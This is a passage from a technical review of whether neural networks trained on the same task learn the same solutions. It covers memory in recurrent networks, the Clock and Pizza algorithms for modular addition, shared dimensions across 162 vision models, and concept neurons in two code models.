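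Given these results, network size may explain some of the difference between the 2019 and 2021 studies that Turner and colleagues attribute to the tasks. The 2019 networks had at least 64 units, and the 2021 networks had at most 50.

### Searching for other solutions on purpose

Training even a large grid of networks yields only the solutions that the training procedure tends to reach. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) therefore trained networks to avoid the usual solution.

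1. Train a reference network on the task in the ordinary way.
2. Train a second network on the same task, adding a penalty if a linear map can predict the reference network's activity from its own.
3. Train a third network with a penalty for similarity to both earlier ones.

The penalty ignores the part of the activity that directly produces the output, since any two networks that do the task well must agree there. It measures how well the new network's activity predicts the reference network's. If it measured the reverse, the new network could keep the old solution and lower the penalty by adding a large amount of irrelevant activity.

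On the three-bit task, ordinary training gave the familiar cube, and each network's activity could be predicted almost perfectly from another's across ten seeds at each of four sizes of starting weights. The first penalised network, by contrast, had no stable fixed point for any of the eight outputs and relied on oscillations around unstable ones. The second had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but none was stable.

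These networks could do the task because a bit has to last only until the next pulse on its input or the end of the trial. A slowly changing pattern can store a bit for that long if the output stays correct.

The alternative networks had small but visible errors in their output, so they do not prove that a network can do the task perfectly without stable fixed points. But on the three-bit task, most networks performed almost equally well under unfamiliar conditions, and the second alternative did moderately better than the standard networks when there was a lot of noise.

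Varying the starting weights changed the solution in van Rossem and Saxe's blob experiment, but here, changing their size from very small to fairly large did not reveal the alternatives. Other solutions can therefore exist even when every routine change of settings produces the same one.

### Why ordinary training favours persistent memories

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, offer an explanation for this preference. They studied a simpler task in which a network receives a number and must output it after a delay. They then looked for solutions that minimised

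activity cost + λ × weight cost

where the activity cost is the total squared activity over time, the weight cost is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much the weights matter.

For a linear network, a high λ favours a single direction of activity that holds the number throughout the delay. Gradient descent from small starting weights leads to a similar solution, even without an explicit penalty. A low λ favours a chain of many directions. The number enters at one end as a weak signal and grows as it passes along the chain, reaching full strength only when the network must output it. This uses little activity but requires large weights.

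Low activity has another price. At each moment of the delay, the network's state and the output's sensitivity to that state must combine to give the right answer. If the state is very small, the sensitivity has to be large, so a little noise in the state becomes a large error in the output. For linear networks, the researchers prove that

activity cost × noise sensitivity ≥ (length of the delay)²

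With a delay of 5 and an activity cost of 5, the noise sensitivity must be at least 5. Cutting the activity cost to 1 would raise the minimum to 25.

The exact bound applies only to linear networks, but nonlinear ones showed a similar trade-off. In tanh networks trained to remember either +1 or −1, a strong preference for small weights gave a stable fixed point for each value. Below a certain λ, the stable fixed points disappeared and the networks used carefully timed bursts of activity instead. Other systems may not favour small weights. In a model of the mouse motor cortex, an intermediate preference for low activity reproduced the recordings better than a preference for small weights alone.

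This gives a plausible reason for the agreement in the 2019 study. All 96 configurations penalised large weights, and all the networks learned by gradient descent. Varying the penalty's strength over a thousandfold range could not show what would happen if training favoured low activity instead. However, the 2026 task requires the right output only at the end of the delay, so its results don't establish that the same preference produces the cube in the three-bit task.

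### What the three-bit task requires

Each network's output is a weighted sum of its activations. Any network that performs the task perfectly, whatever its architecture, must therefore have states that land on the eight corners of a cube when projected onto its three output directions, and each pulse must move the network to the correct corner. The task does not determine the shape of the rest of the activity, and this shape varied with architecture and activation function.

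Stable fixed points fall between universal features and artefacts of design. They recurred across four architectures, so they are not an artefact of any one architecture, but networks trained with a different preference came close to the same performance without them. The best current explanation is that they reflect both the task and the tendencies of ordinary training. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* still states that "networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions". Given the timing networks of Turner and colleagues, that claim is too general even for ordinary training.

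The alternative networks make small errors, which leaves some doubt about whether the task requires stable fixed points. The case that it doesn't would be much stronger if further training or more units brought their error down to that of the standard networks while their fixed points stayed unstable. If stable fixed points returned as the error fell, the task would constrain the dynamics more than it now appears to.

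## Deciding whether two circuits are the same: modular addition

Recurrent networks could seem to agree or differ depending on whether researchers compared their fixed points or their geometry. Comparing circuits raises the same problem. The best-studied case is *modular addition*, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by *n*. With *n* = 59, 40 + 30 gives 11. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so a researcher can test a small network on all of them and trace nearly the whole computation. Even so, researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether two standard designs learn the same circuit.

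### Numbers on circles

Networks trained on this task often arrange the numbers 0 to 58 around circles. On a circle of frequency *f*, the number *a* has the position

(cos(2π*fa*/59), sin(2π*fa*/59))

At frequency 1, the numbers go round the circle in counting order. At frequency 17, each number is 17/59 of a turn beyond the previous one, so the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52 (7 × 17 is 119, which is two full turns of 59 steps plus one step).

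Adding two numbers now amounts to adding two angles, and a total above 58 wraps round to the right place by itself. The network gives each possible answer *c* a score close to

cos(2π*f*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59)

which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other. One circle separates the answers badly. At frequency 1, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.994. Networks therefore add up the scores from several circles. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer totals 3 and its closest rival only 1.94, because an answer that is near the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

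### One family of algorithms, different choices within it

Chughtai and colleagues treated modular addition as one case of a more general task. In a mathematical *group*, any two elements combine to give a third. The numbers 0 to 58 form a group under modular addition. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another, in which combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. The general algorithm has three steps.

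1. Turn each input into a matrix.
2. Multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix of the correct answer.
3. Compare the product with the matrix of every possible answer and choose the best match.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the comparison in step 3 gives twice the cosine score above. Each frequency is a different way of turning numbers into rotations. Reorderings also have several basic sets of matrices (*irreducible representations*). The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two of the six nontrivial ones, and those two accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its output scores. When the researchers kept only that part of the output, the error on new examples fell by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

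Networks trained with different seeds and settings shared this algorithm but differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. The paper therefore favoured weak universality.

Even the shared algorithm is disputed. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), a later team led by Dashiell Stander found a different mechanism in networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions. Those networks sorted the reorderings into *cosets*, which are equal-sized classes of related elements, and computed which coset contained the answer.

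### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued that even modular addition can be solved by more than one algorithm. The study trained small transformers with *n* = 59 and varied only the attention, which combines information from the two inputs. In the standard design, learnable attention weights depend on the inputs, so the network can in effect multiply one input by the other. The other design uses constant weights, so attention can only add the inputs.

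If *x* and *y* are the angles of *a* and *b*, the *Clock*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, maps the pair to the angle *x* + *y* on the circle. This requires multiplication, since cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

The *Pizza* simply adds the two points, and a standard identity shows where the sum lies:

(cos *x* + cos *y*, sin *x* + sin *y*) = 2 cos((*x* − *y*)/2) × (cos((*x* + *y*)/2), sin((*x* + *y*)/2))

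The sum points at half the correct angle, or in the opposite direction. The sums for all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, like the middle line of two opposite pizza slices. The next layer can double the angle without multiplying anything, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values.

The two methods differ in how far a pair lies from the centre. The distance is always 1 in the Clock, but in the Pizza, at frequency 1, it is 2|cos(π(*a* − *b*)/59)|. The four pairs below all have the answer 10.

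| Pair | Steps apart on the circle | Distance from centre, Clock | Distance from centre, Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.72 |
| 54 and 15 | 20 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 and 49 | 29 | 1 | 0.05 |

(Zhong and colleagues average the two points instead of adding them, which halves the Pizza distances.) All four pairs land on the same point in the Clock, but in the Pizza, 20 and 49 land almost at the centre, where the slices meet and a little noise can change the answer. A network that uses the Pizza therefore needs other circles where those two numbers are closer together.

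Zhong and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that the two designs used different methods. One measure, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how an output score responds to small changes in the first input's position and in the second's. The responses should be identical if the network only adds the inputs, and generally different if it multiplies them. The average cosine similarity between the responses was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with learnable attention. Another measure, *distance irrelevance*, is near 0 if the difference between the inputs determines the correct answer's score and near 1 if the difference hardly matters. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with learnable attention.

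They also removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network's number positions. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as expected from a Pizza. With learnable attention, accuracy after the same removal didn't depend on the difference.

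In networks that mixed the two kinds of attention, the algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the learnable share rose. Some networks may have used a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

These comparisons covered only networks whose number positions formed clear circles, and most networks did not qualify. About 34% of the one-layer transformers qualified, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks for future study.

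### The case for a single algorithm

Two papers from 2025 argue that the Clock and the Pizza are not really different solutions. The papers are not independent, since all five people who wrote the first also worked on the second.

The first, by McCracken and colleagues, proposes a common algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If *n* is a product of numbers without common factors, the theorem gives a way to recover a sum modulo *n* from its remainders when divided by those numbers. For *n* = 91 = 7 × 13, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder defines a coset, and the answer is the number that belongs to both cosets.

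Since 59 is prime, it has no such factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks instead use *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. At frequency 17, one such set is 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14. A group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set like this, and groups with other frequencies narrow it further.

They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. If a network's frequencies are random, five are enough when *n* = 59 to give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer scores higher than every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. When *n* = 5,900, nine are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of *n*. When *n* was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

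Most of the experimental support concerns *simple neurons*. Before the activation function, a simple neuron computes

cos(*x* + *φ*) + cos(*y* + *ψ*)

where the phases *φ* and *ψ* determine which values of each input excite it most. McCracken and colleagues found that simple neurons described the first layer well in every design. In networks without attention, they could replace every neuron with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. The later layers of transformers also needed waves that depend on the sum of the inputs.

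This is good evidence that the designs have a lot in common, but the proposed algorithm is loosely specified. It requires a modest number of frequencies and neurons that pick out different approximate cosets, so the Clock and the Pizza could both satisfy it. McCracken and colleagues accept this, writing that networks can compute the features with "very different pizza or clock circuits".

*On the geometry and topology of representations* goes further and argues that the Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. It compares the two attention designs with two simpler networks, one that adds the two inputs' positions before its first layer of neurons and one that receives them side by side. The comparison has four steps.

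1. Record each first-layer neuron's value, before the activation function, for all 3,481 pairs.
2. Find each neuron's main frequency with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves.
3. Put all neurons with the same frequency into one table, with a row for each pair and a column for each neuron.
4. Use principal component analysis to find how many independent directions the rows vary along.

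For both attention designs and for the network that adds its inputs, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the pairs formed a Pizza disc. For the network with side-by-side inputs, four components each explained about 25%, and the pairs formed a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. Zhong and colleagues had published the two attention networks used in this test, so a difference in training can't explain the conflicting conclusions.

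The formula for a simple neuron explains both shapes. If *φ* and *ψ* are equal, it becomes

(cos *x* + cos *y*) cos *φ* − (sin *x* + sin *y*) sin *φ*

Every neuron in the group is then a mixture of the same two quantities, the coordinates of the Pizza disc. If the phases are unrelated, the group needs cos *x*, sin *x*, cos *y* and sin *y* separately, which gives the torus.

The researchers could therefore check hundreds of networks by looking only at phases. They recorded which pair activated each neuron most and compared the designs using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The two attention designs differed by 0.02 to 0.03, while each differed from the side-by-side network by about 0.17 to 0.21. A separate analysis that counted the holes in each shape, with 100 seeds per model, gave the same grouping.

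### Why a different unit gave a different verdict

A single neuron produces one number for each pair, so it can't show whether its group forms a disc or a torus. Two neurons with different frequencies can also look unrelated even when their groups have the same shape. Grouping the neurons by frequency solves both problems.

Zhong and colleagues' summary measures have the opposite weakness, because they combine all the frequencies and every step up to the output. On a single Pizza circle of frequency 1, the correct answer's score falls to about 3% of its maximum when the inputs are 29 apart. If a network adds three Pizza circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the lowest total is about 30% of the maximum, because no difference between the inputs gives a low score on all three circles. A network made entirely of Pizzas could therefore appear less sensitive to the difference between the inputs,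 depending on which frequencies it learned.

But the earlier evidence is still relevant despite the groups. When *On the geometry and topology of representations* recalculated gradient symmetricity over all combinations of inputs and outputs, the two attention designs overlapped but differed considerably, by 0.775 on the same kind of statistic, compared with 1.35 for the constant-attention and side-by-side networks. The paper's appendix also describes both attention designs as "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they form the same disc as a network that adds its inputs.

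A small Clock component could explain part of this. The paper reports that a few first-layer neurons in the learnable-attention design respond to the sum of the inputs, which requires something like multiplication. Suppose a group combined a Pizza disc with a Clock circle of radius 0.1. The circle would contribute 0.5% of the variance, so two components would still explain more than 99%. But for inputs 29 steps apart, the disc's signal is only 0.05, and the Clock's would be twice as strong. The Clock could then matter most for the pairs that a Pizza handles badly.

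This possibility could be tested by removing the small component and checking the accuracy on those pairs. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the claim that the two attention designs have nearly the same first-layer geometry, but not the claim that learnable attention adds nothing important.

### Is a disc the same solution as a torus?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* also tries to include the side-by-side network as a case of the same algorithm. A linear projection that adds the two cosines together and the two sines together turns the torus into the disc, so the paper treats the disc as a simpler member of the same class of shapes. It suggests that universality may mean networks recover either one universal shape or a linear projection of it.

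The mathematics is correct, but the projection loses information. The pairs (0, 29), with answer 29, and (15, 44), with answer 0, are only 0.08 apart on the disc at frequency 1 but 2.03 apart on the torus. The side-by-side network therefore has no particular difficulty with opposite numbers, and the paper finds that its neurons respond about equally strongly to all pairs.

Whether the shapes count as equivalent depends on the measure. For the ideal shapes at one frequency, the scores follow directly from the formulas.

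| Measure, over all 3,481 pairs | Disc and torus | Disc and Clock circle |
|---|---|---|
| Average canonical correlation | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0 |
| Variance in the disc that the other shape predicts linearly | 100% | 0% |
| Variance in the other shape that the disc predicts linearly | 50% | 0% |
| Same number of holes? | No | No |

Finding a disc instead of a Clock circle in the learnable-attention network was a substantial result because, as the last column shows, the two are linearly unrelated. A linear map can produce the disc from the torus, but it can't rebuild the torus from the disc.

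The proposed definition is also too loose, because it requires only a linear projection of the torus. Another projection keeps the position of *a* and discards *b*, and a network with only that representation would satisfy the definition but could not add. A useful definition must at least require the projection to preserve what the network needs for the task. With that condition, it is reasonable to say that all four designs follow one general strategy, but the side-by-side network carries it out differently.

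In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) give a more explicit definition, under which two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They also argue that whether two explanations are equivalent depends on the level of detail at which the researcher describes the computation, and that defining equivalence without choosing a level gives absurd results.

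To compare two networks without first explaining how either works, they alter parts of each that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether each altered copy's representations are closer to its original's or to the other network's. The score is 0 if the original is always closer, and 1 if it is no closer on average than the other network.

They tried this on networks they had hand-programmed to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. A researcher would group the four sorting programs together if asking whether they all sort, but not if asking whether they sort in the same way. Applying the test to the attention designs could provide an independent check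 on the Clock–Pizza dispute.

### What independent work adds

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler network that receives the sum of the two inputs' vectors, and finds a version of the Pizza algorithm. Each neuron's contribution contains the factor cos²(π*f*(*a* − *b*)/*n*), so it weakens when the inputs are nearly opposite. Even when the neurons cover every frequency and their phases are evenly spread, the output has false peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*. The network still gives the correct answer because the peak at *a* + *b* is about twice as high.

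They also replaced the trained network's ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4% with a linear or cubic function, which is chance level for 23 possible answers. This supports the idea that the network needs something like an absolute value. But the network's design adds the inputs before they reach any neuron, so it could hardly have learned a torus, and the result can't be used to infer what learnable attention does.

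He and colleagues help explain why the frequencies vary between seeds. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies that grow at different rates. One frequency eventually dominates the neuron, and it is more likely to be one that starts out strong and whose phases in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are already well aligned.

The older labels are also still in use. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) compares the weights in its own mathematical construction for ReLU networks to those of the Pizza. This comparison shows that the Pizza is a useful description, but it is not evidence about whether trained networks also learn the Clock.

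The choice of unit of comparison matters in large models too. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a circuit of 28 neurons in one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which the model uses for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The circuit runs several computations in parallel. Each is ambiguous by itself, and they identify the answer only when combined. Comparing one of these computations with its nearest counterpart in another model might therefore show a poor match even if the two complete circuits added in the same way.

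## Tracing a difference to architecture, objective or training data

In the modular addition experiments, researchers could train hundreds of small networks and change only the attention. With large vision models, they mostly have to look for groups of published models that differ in only one respect. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this with 162 models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* to find out which features recur across the models, and whether architecture, objective or training data determines how much a model has in common with the others.

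### From activations to comparable dimensions

The researchers ran every model on 22,248 photographs of objects, twelve from each of 1,854 categories, and recorded the activations in each model's penultimate layer.

1. For each model, calculate the similarity of every pair of photographs as exp(−distance²/2σ²). The distance is the straight-line distance between the two sets of activations, and σ is a scale chosen for each model.
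2. Give each photograph 50 numbers, none of them negative. Choose them so that multiplying two photographs' numbers position by position and adding the products comes as close as possible to the similarity from step 1. Each of the 50 positions is a *dimension*.
3. Match the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with those of another. The score for a matched pair is the squared cosine similarity of their values over all the photographs.
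4. Correct the score for chance by shuffling the photographs 1,000 times.
5. Average each dimension's corrected scores over the other 161 models. The result is its *universality*.

The best σ was usually a little under half the median distance. If σ is exactly half, two photographs at the median distance have a similarity of exp(−2), or 0.14, and two at half that distance have a similarity of 0.61.

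The ban on negative numbers in step 2 matters for matching because it largely fixes the dimensions. Without it, rotating the 50 numbers would produce endless equally good solutions, since rotation leaves every sum of products unchanged. Most rotations would make some numbers negative, so the ban rules them out.

Across all 8,100 dimensions, universality ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeating step 2 on the same model from different random starts gave a median agreement of 0.84, so the highest score was 64% of this stability ceiling. The percentage is rough because the ceiling leaves out variation between training runs, which would lower it. The ceiling is also a median over all dimensions, and the most universal dimension may be unusually stable, which would make its own ceiling higher.

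The trained models' average universality was 0.196. Random noise scored 0.030 against these models, raw pixels 0.031 and untrained networks 0.047. However, the untrained networks agreed with *one another* at 0.223, slightly more than the trained ones did, so the amount of agreement is not by itself evidence of learning. Training mainly changed which dimensions the networks had in common.

### What the shared dimensions contain

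Online participants looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They judged whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual property such as colour or texture, both, or neither. The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared a concept, with or without a visual property.

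One dimension with a universality of 0.30 had its highest values for prepared food. Another, at 0.15, had its highest values for round, dial-like objects, many of them metallic. A third, at 0.01, mixed animals, vehicles, food and landscapes, and none of the ten raters could find a common feature.

Individual raters agreed with the majority only about two-thirds of the time, but a check without raters gave a similar result. The researchers tried to predict each dimension's values from a language model's representation of the objects' names. More universal dimensions tended to be easier to predict this way (a rank correlation of 0.62). How well simple image statistics, such as contrast and colour, predicted a dimension had no relationship with its universality.

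Part of this result depends on the choice of layer. A classifier's penultimate layer comes just before the output, where the network has to separate categories. Raters labelled only 3% of dimensions as purely conceptual in layers a tenth of the way through the models. The more universal dimensions in those layers still tended to have more conceptual content, but the correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.61 in the penultimate layer.

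Mahner and colleagues removed each of a model's 50 dimensions in turn and measured how much worse the other 49 reproduced the model's similarities between photographs. The loss had almost no relationship with the removed dimension's universality (a rank correlation of 0.01), so it would be a mistake to dismiss the model-specific dimensions as noise.

Some dimensions that appear specific to one model may be artefacts of step 2. If a dimension changes when the researcher splits the same model's similarities into dimensions again, it is unlikely to recur in other models. The stability of individual dimensions ranged from 0.23 to 0.995. Comparing each dimension's universality with its stability would show how many dimensions are specific to a model and how many are merely unstable.

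### The controlled contrasts

For each model, Mahner and colleagues averaged the universality of its 50 dimensions. They then compared groups of models that differed in one design choice while the others stayed roughly the same.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Models | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Classification of ImageNet-1K | 64 | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
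| Objective: type of visual task | ResNet-50 architecture, images | 23 | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Objective: contrastive or other self-supervised learning | ResNet-50 architecture, ImageNet | 10 | *g* = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| Objective: images only, captions, or both | Vision transformer, images | 9 | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Training data: ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K | Architecture family | 12 | *g* = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

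Here *g* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. ω² (omega squared) estimates the share of the variation between models that their group accounts for. With *m* groups and *N* models, it is

ω² = (F − 1)(*m* − 1) / [(F − 1)(*m* − 1) + *N*]

where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The architecture contrast covered 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, six MLP-Mixers (a design that uses neither convolution nor attention) and three hybrids. F was 2.54, so ω² is 4.62/68.62, or 0.07. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.29.

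The clear effect came from 25 networks in the Taskonomy benchmark, which shared an architecture and training images but learned different tasks. Two of them were left out of the test because each was the only example of its type. Networks that learned to recognise objects or scenes were the most universal, followed by those that learned tasks about depth and geometry. Networks for two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise from a picture, were the least universal. Average universality by task type ranged from 0.05 to 0.12.

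Another comparison covered seven CLIP models with the same architecture and objective, each trained on a different huge collection of captioned images. Their universality varied less than that of seven models drawn at random from the full set (p = 0.009).

Mahner and colleagues conclude that "no single inductive bias accounts for universality", where an inductive bias is a design choice that favours some solutions over others. They say the objective may slightly affect universality in some groups of models.

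### What the null results can rule out

A p-value above 0.05 means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a large one, especially when there are few models. The contrast between images, captions and both had only nine models, so after correction for five tests, ω² would have had to reach about 0.69 to count as significant. An effect as large as the one in the Taskonomy networks would have gone undetected.

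The observed ω² in that contrast was 0.38, which is not small. With ten models per objective instead of three, the same ω² would have given an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0005. The comparison of self-supervised methods also showed a large difference. The contrastive methods, which train a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image, were ahead by 1.76 standard deviations, with an uncorrected p-value of about 0.013. Both results are better described as unresolved than as evidence that the objective makes no difference.

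The architecture contrast is more informative because it includes 64 models. Based on this contrast, architecture probably doesn't account for most of the variation in universality, but it could still account for more than a quarter. To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers should decide in advance how small it would have to be, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the limit were 10% of the variation, this contrast would not support that claim.

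The estimated difference between models trained on ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K is close to zero, but by a rough calculation its interval runs from about −1.3 to +1 standard deviations. The researchers matched the two sets of six models by architecture family but used a test for unrelated groups. Comparing each model with its counterpart might have given a more precise estimate. ImageNet-1K is also a subset of ImageNet-21K, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of training on different kinds of images.

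The test on the CLIP models has a different weakness. Seven models drawn at random differ in architecture, objective and data, so they should vary more than seven models from one family. The result suggests that the choice between large web collections matters less than all the design choices combined, but not that training data has no effect.

Training on narrower data seemed to lower universality. In an appendix, Mahner and colleagues compare four networks with the same architecture and objective. The network trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, the one trained on scenes 0.086, and two trained on varied objects 0.102 and 0.106. With one network per dataset, we can't tell how much of the difference is variation between seeds. But the face collection was more than twice the size of ImageNet-1K, so a shortage of images doesn't explain its low score.

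The Taskonomy networks also suggest that training data matters. Even the most universal type averaged only 0.12, against a median of 0.22 for the full set. Some ordinary ImageNet classifiers share its ResNet-50 architecture and also learned to recognise objects, so neither architecture nor the general type of task can explain the whole gap. Taskonomy's training images, which show the interiors of buildings, are the most likely explanation.

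If "no single inductive bias accounts for universality" means that universal dimensions don't depend on one particular architecture, objective or dataset, the study supports it well. If it means that these choices hardly affect how universal a model is, the Taskonomy result contradicts it for the objective, and the other contrasts are mostly too small to settle the matter.

Even a precise null result for average universality would leave open whether particular features depend on architecture. Suppose that all 99 convolutional networks in the pool shared a dimension that no other model had, and agreed on it as well as the stability ceiling allows. Its universality would be 98 × 0.84/161, or 0.51, close to the highest score in the study. Most dimensions can't be like this, because when Mahner and colleagues recalculated universality using only models from other architecture classes, the scores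 correlated at 0.83 with the originals. To find such dimensions, a researcher would have to calculate each dimension's agreement within and between architectures separately.

### Evidence from monkeys and people

If design choices don't explain why models agree, the shared dimensions may reflect the visual world. Mahner and colleagues reasoned that animals' brains should contain similar dimensions, because the same world shaped those brains. They tested this with recordings from two macaques that had viewed the same photographs, taken from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. Models with higher universality predicted the recordings better (a correlation of 0.74). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions also predicted the recordings better than the other half.

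Human judgments gave a similar result. In about 4.6 million trials, people saw three objects and chose the one least like the other two. The universal halves of the models predicted 42% of these choices on average and the model-specific halves 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

This evidence is hard to explain if the shared dimensions are artefacts of how people build neural networks. But the correlations across models may make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 162 models are not independent. The Taskonomy networks all have low universality. If they also predict brains badly, this one family, trained on unusual images, could account for part of the correlations. The comparison between the two halves of each model largely avoids this problem.

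The monkey recordings are also better evidence than the human choices that the relevant dimensions are learned. Among untrained networks, a network's agreement with other untrained networks correlated with how well it predicted human choices (0.67), but not with how well it predicted the monkey recordings (0.06).

Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models suit tasks that people find useful, and that their images show everyday objects. Both could favour dimensions that match human concepts. A set of satellite images or microscope slides might give different results.

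They also examined nine models that had received extra training to match human similarity judgments. Universality rose in eight of them, and the average increased from 0.203 to 0.258. The researchers present this as further evidence of a link between universality and human vision. Because it is a controlled comparison of each model before and after the extra training, it also shows that changing what a model learns to do can make it more universal.

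### Three earlier studies of vision models

Most of the 162 models came from a collection that Conwell, Prince and colleagues used in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (2024). They compared groups of models to see which design choices affect how well a model predicts brain activity, and found that training data mattered more than architecture. This doesn't contradict the later null result for ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K, which concerned how well models agree with each other.

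Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, used separate sets of networks to study different design choices. One set had 20 networks that differed only in their seed, another had 19 architectures trained on ImageNet, and a third had nine networks with the same architecture but different tasks. They split each layer's activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then used linear regression to predict each component from each of the other networks, and defined the component's universality as the average accuracy of these predictions. They used the same method to measure how well each component could be predicted from the brain scans of eight people who had looked at 872 photographs.

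In all three sets, most components were close to zero on both measures, and a small group scored high on both. Few components resembled the brain but were specific to certain networks. Keeping fewer than ten of a network's most universal dimensions hardly reduced its overall similarity to the brain. Untrained networks also shared components, but these resembled the brain much less.

The set with different seeds gives this study a baseline that Mahner and colleagues' contrasts lack. The pattern looked much the same whether the networks differed in seed, architecture or task, so Chen and Bonner concluded that architecture and task have only a weak influence on what networks share with one another and with the brain. However, the networks with different seeds had a smaller architecture and a smaller training set than those in the architecture set. Comparing the two sets therefore can't show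 exactly how much agreement is lost when only the architecture changes. Chen and Bonner didn't deliberately vary the training images in any of the sets, so the shared components could still depend on those images.

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) compares the weights of convolutional networks instead of their activations. The spatial filters it reports, small patterns of weights over neighbouring pixels, also appeared when the labels were random. Random labels give no information about what a photograph shows, so these filters can't depend on learning real categories. The images, the architecture and gradient descent remain possible causes. Randomising the labels changes what the network has to learn about the images without changing the images themselves, whereas the two usually change together. The result concerns simple spatial patterns, so it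 doesn't show that dimensions for food or animals would also appear with random labels.

### Two programming languages and two models

*What, Where, and How* compared two code models across two programming languages to separate the influence of the language from that of the model. It examined how Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B process 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust.

For each concept, such as a "for" loop, he wrote one set of prompts that used the concept and another in which the same keyword appeared only in a comment, a string or a name. For each set, he recorded the neurons that were active on every prompt. The *concept fraction* is the share of neurons recorded for the first set that were not recorded for the second. If 200 neurons are active on all the loop prompts, and 150 of them are also active on all the prompts in the second set, the concept fraction is 50/200,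 or 0.25.

The study gave a different answer for each of three properties.

| Property | Result | What it followed |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts have the highest fractions | The models' rankings correlated at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust | Task |
| How high the fractions are | On average, 2.9 times as high for Rust as for Python in Qwen, and 2.1 times in DeepSeek | Language |
| Where the fractions peak | Layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek | Model |

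The table shows why "do the two models have the same circuits?" is too broad a question. A researcher who tested only Python could not tell whether the difference in depth applied to the models in general or only to how they handle Python.

However, the grid does not fully support the labels in the last column. The rankings could agree because of the task, but they could also agree because the models learned from much of the same public code. The label "Model" covers every difference between the two models.

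The difference in depth could also depend partly on the method. The researcher counted a neuron as active if the absolute value of its activation exceeded 0.5, and used this threshold for every layer of both models, although typical activation sizes may vary between layers and models. For six Python keywords, DeepSeek had almost no active neurons before about layer 10, so a peak at layers 6 to 7 for these concepts may depend on very few neurons. Repeating the analysis with the same percentage of neurons counted as active in each layer would show whether the gap remains. The researcher also removed neurons to test their function, but only in Qwen and only for Python. The effect of removal was clearly specific to the concept for four of the seven concepts listed, including "import" and "while".

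### When the inputs decide which cause appears

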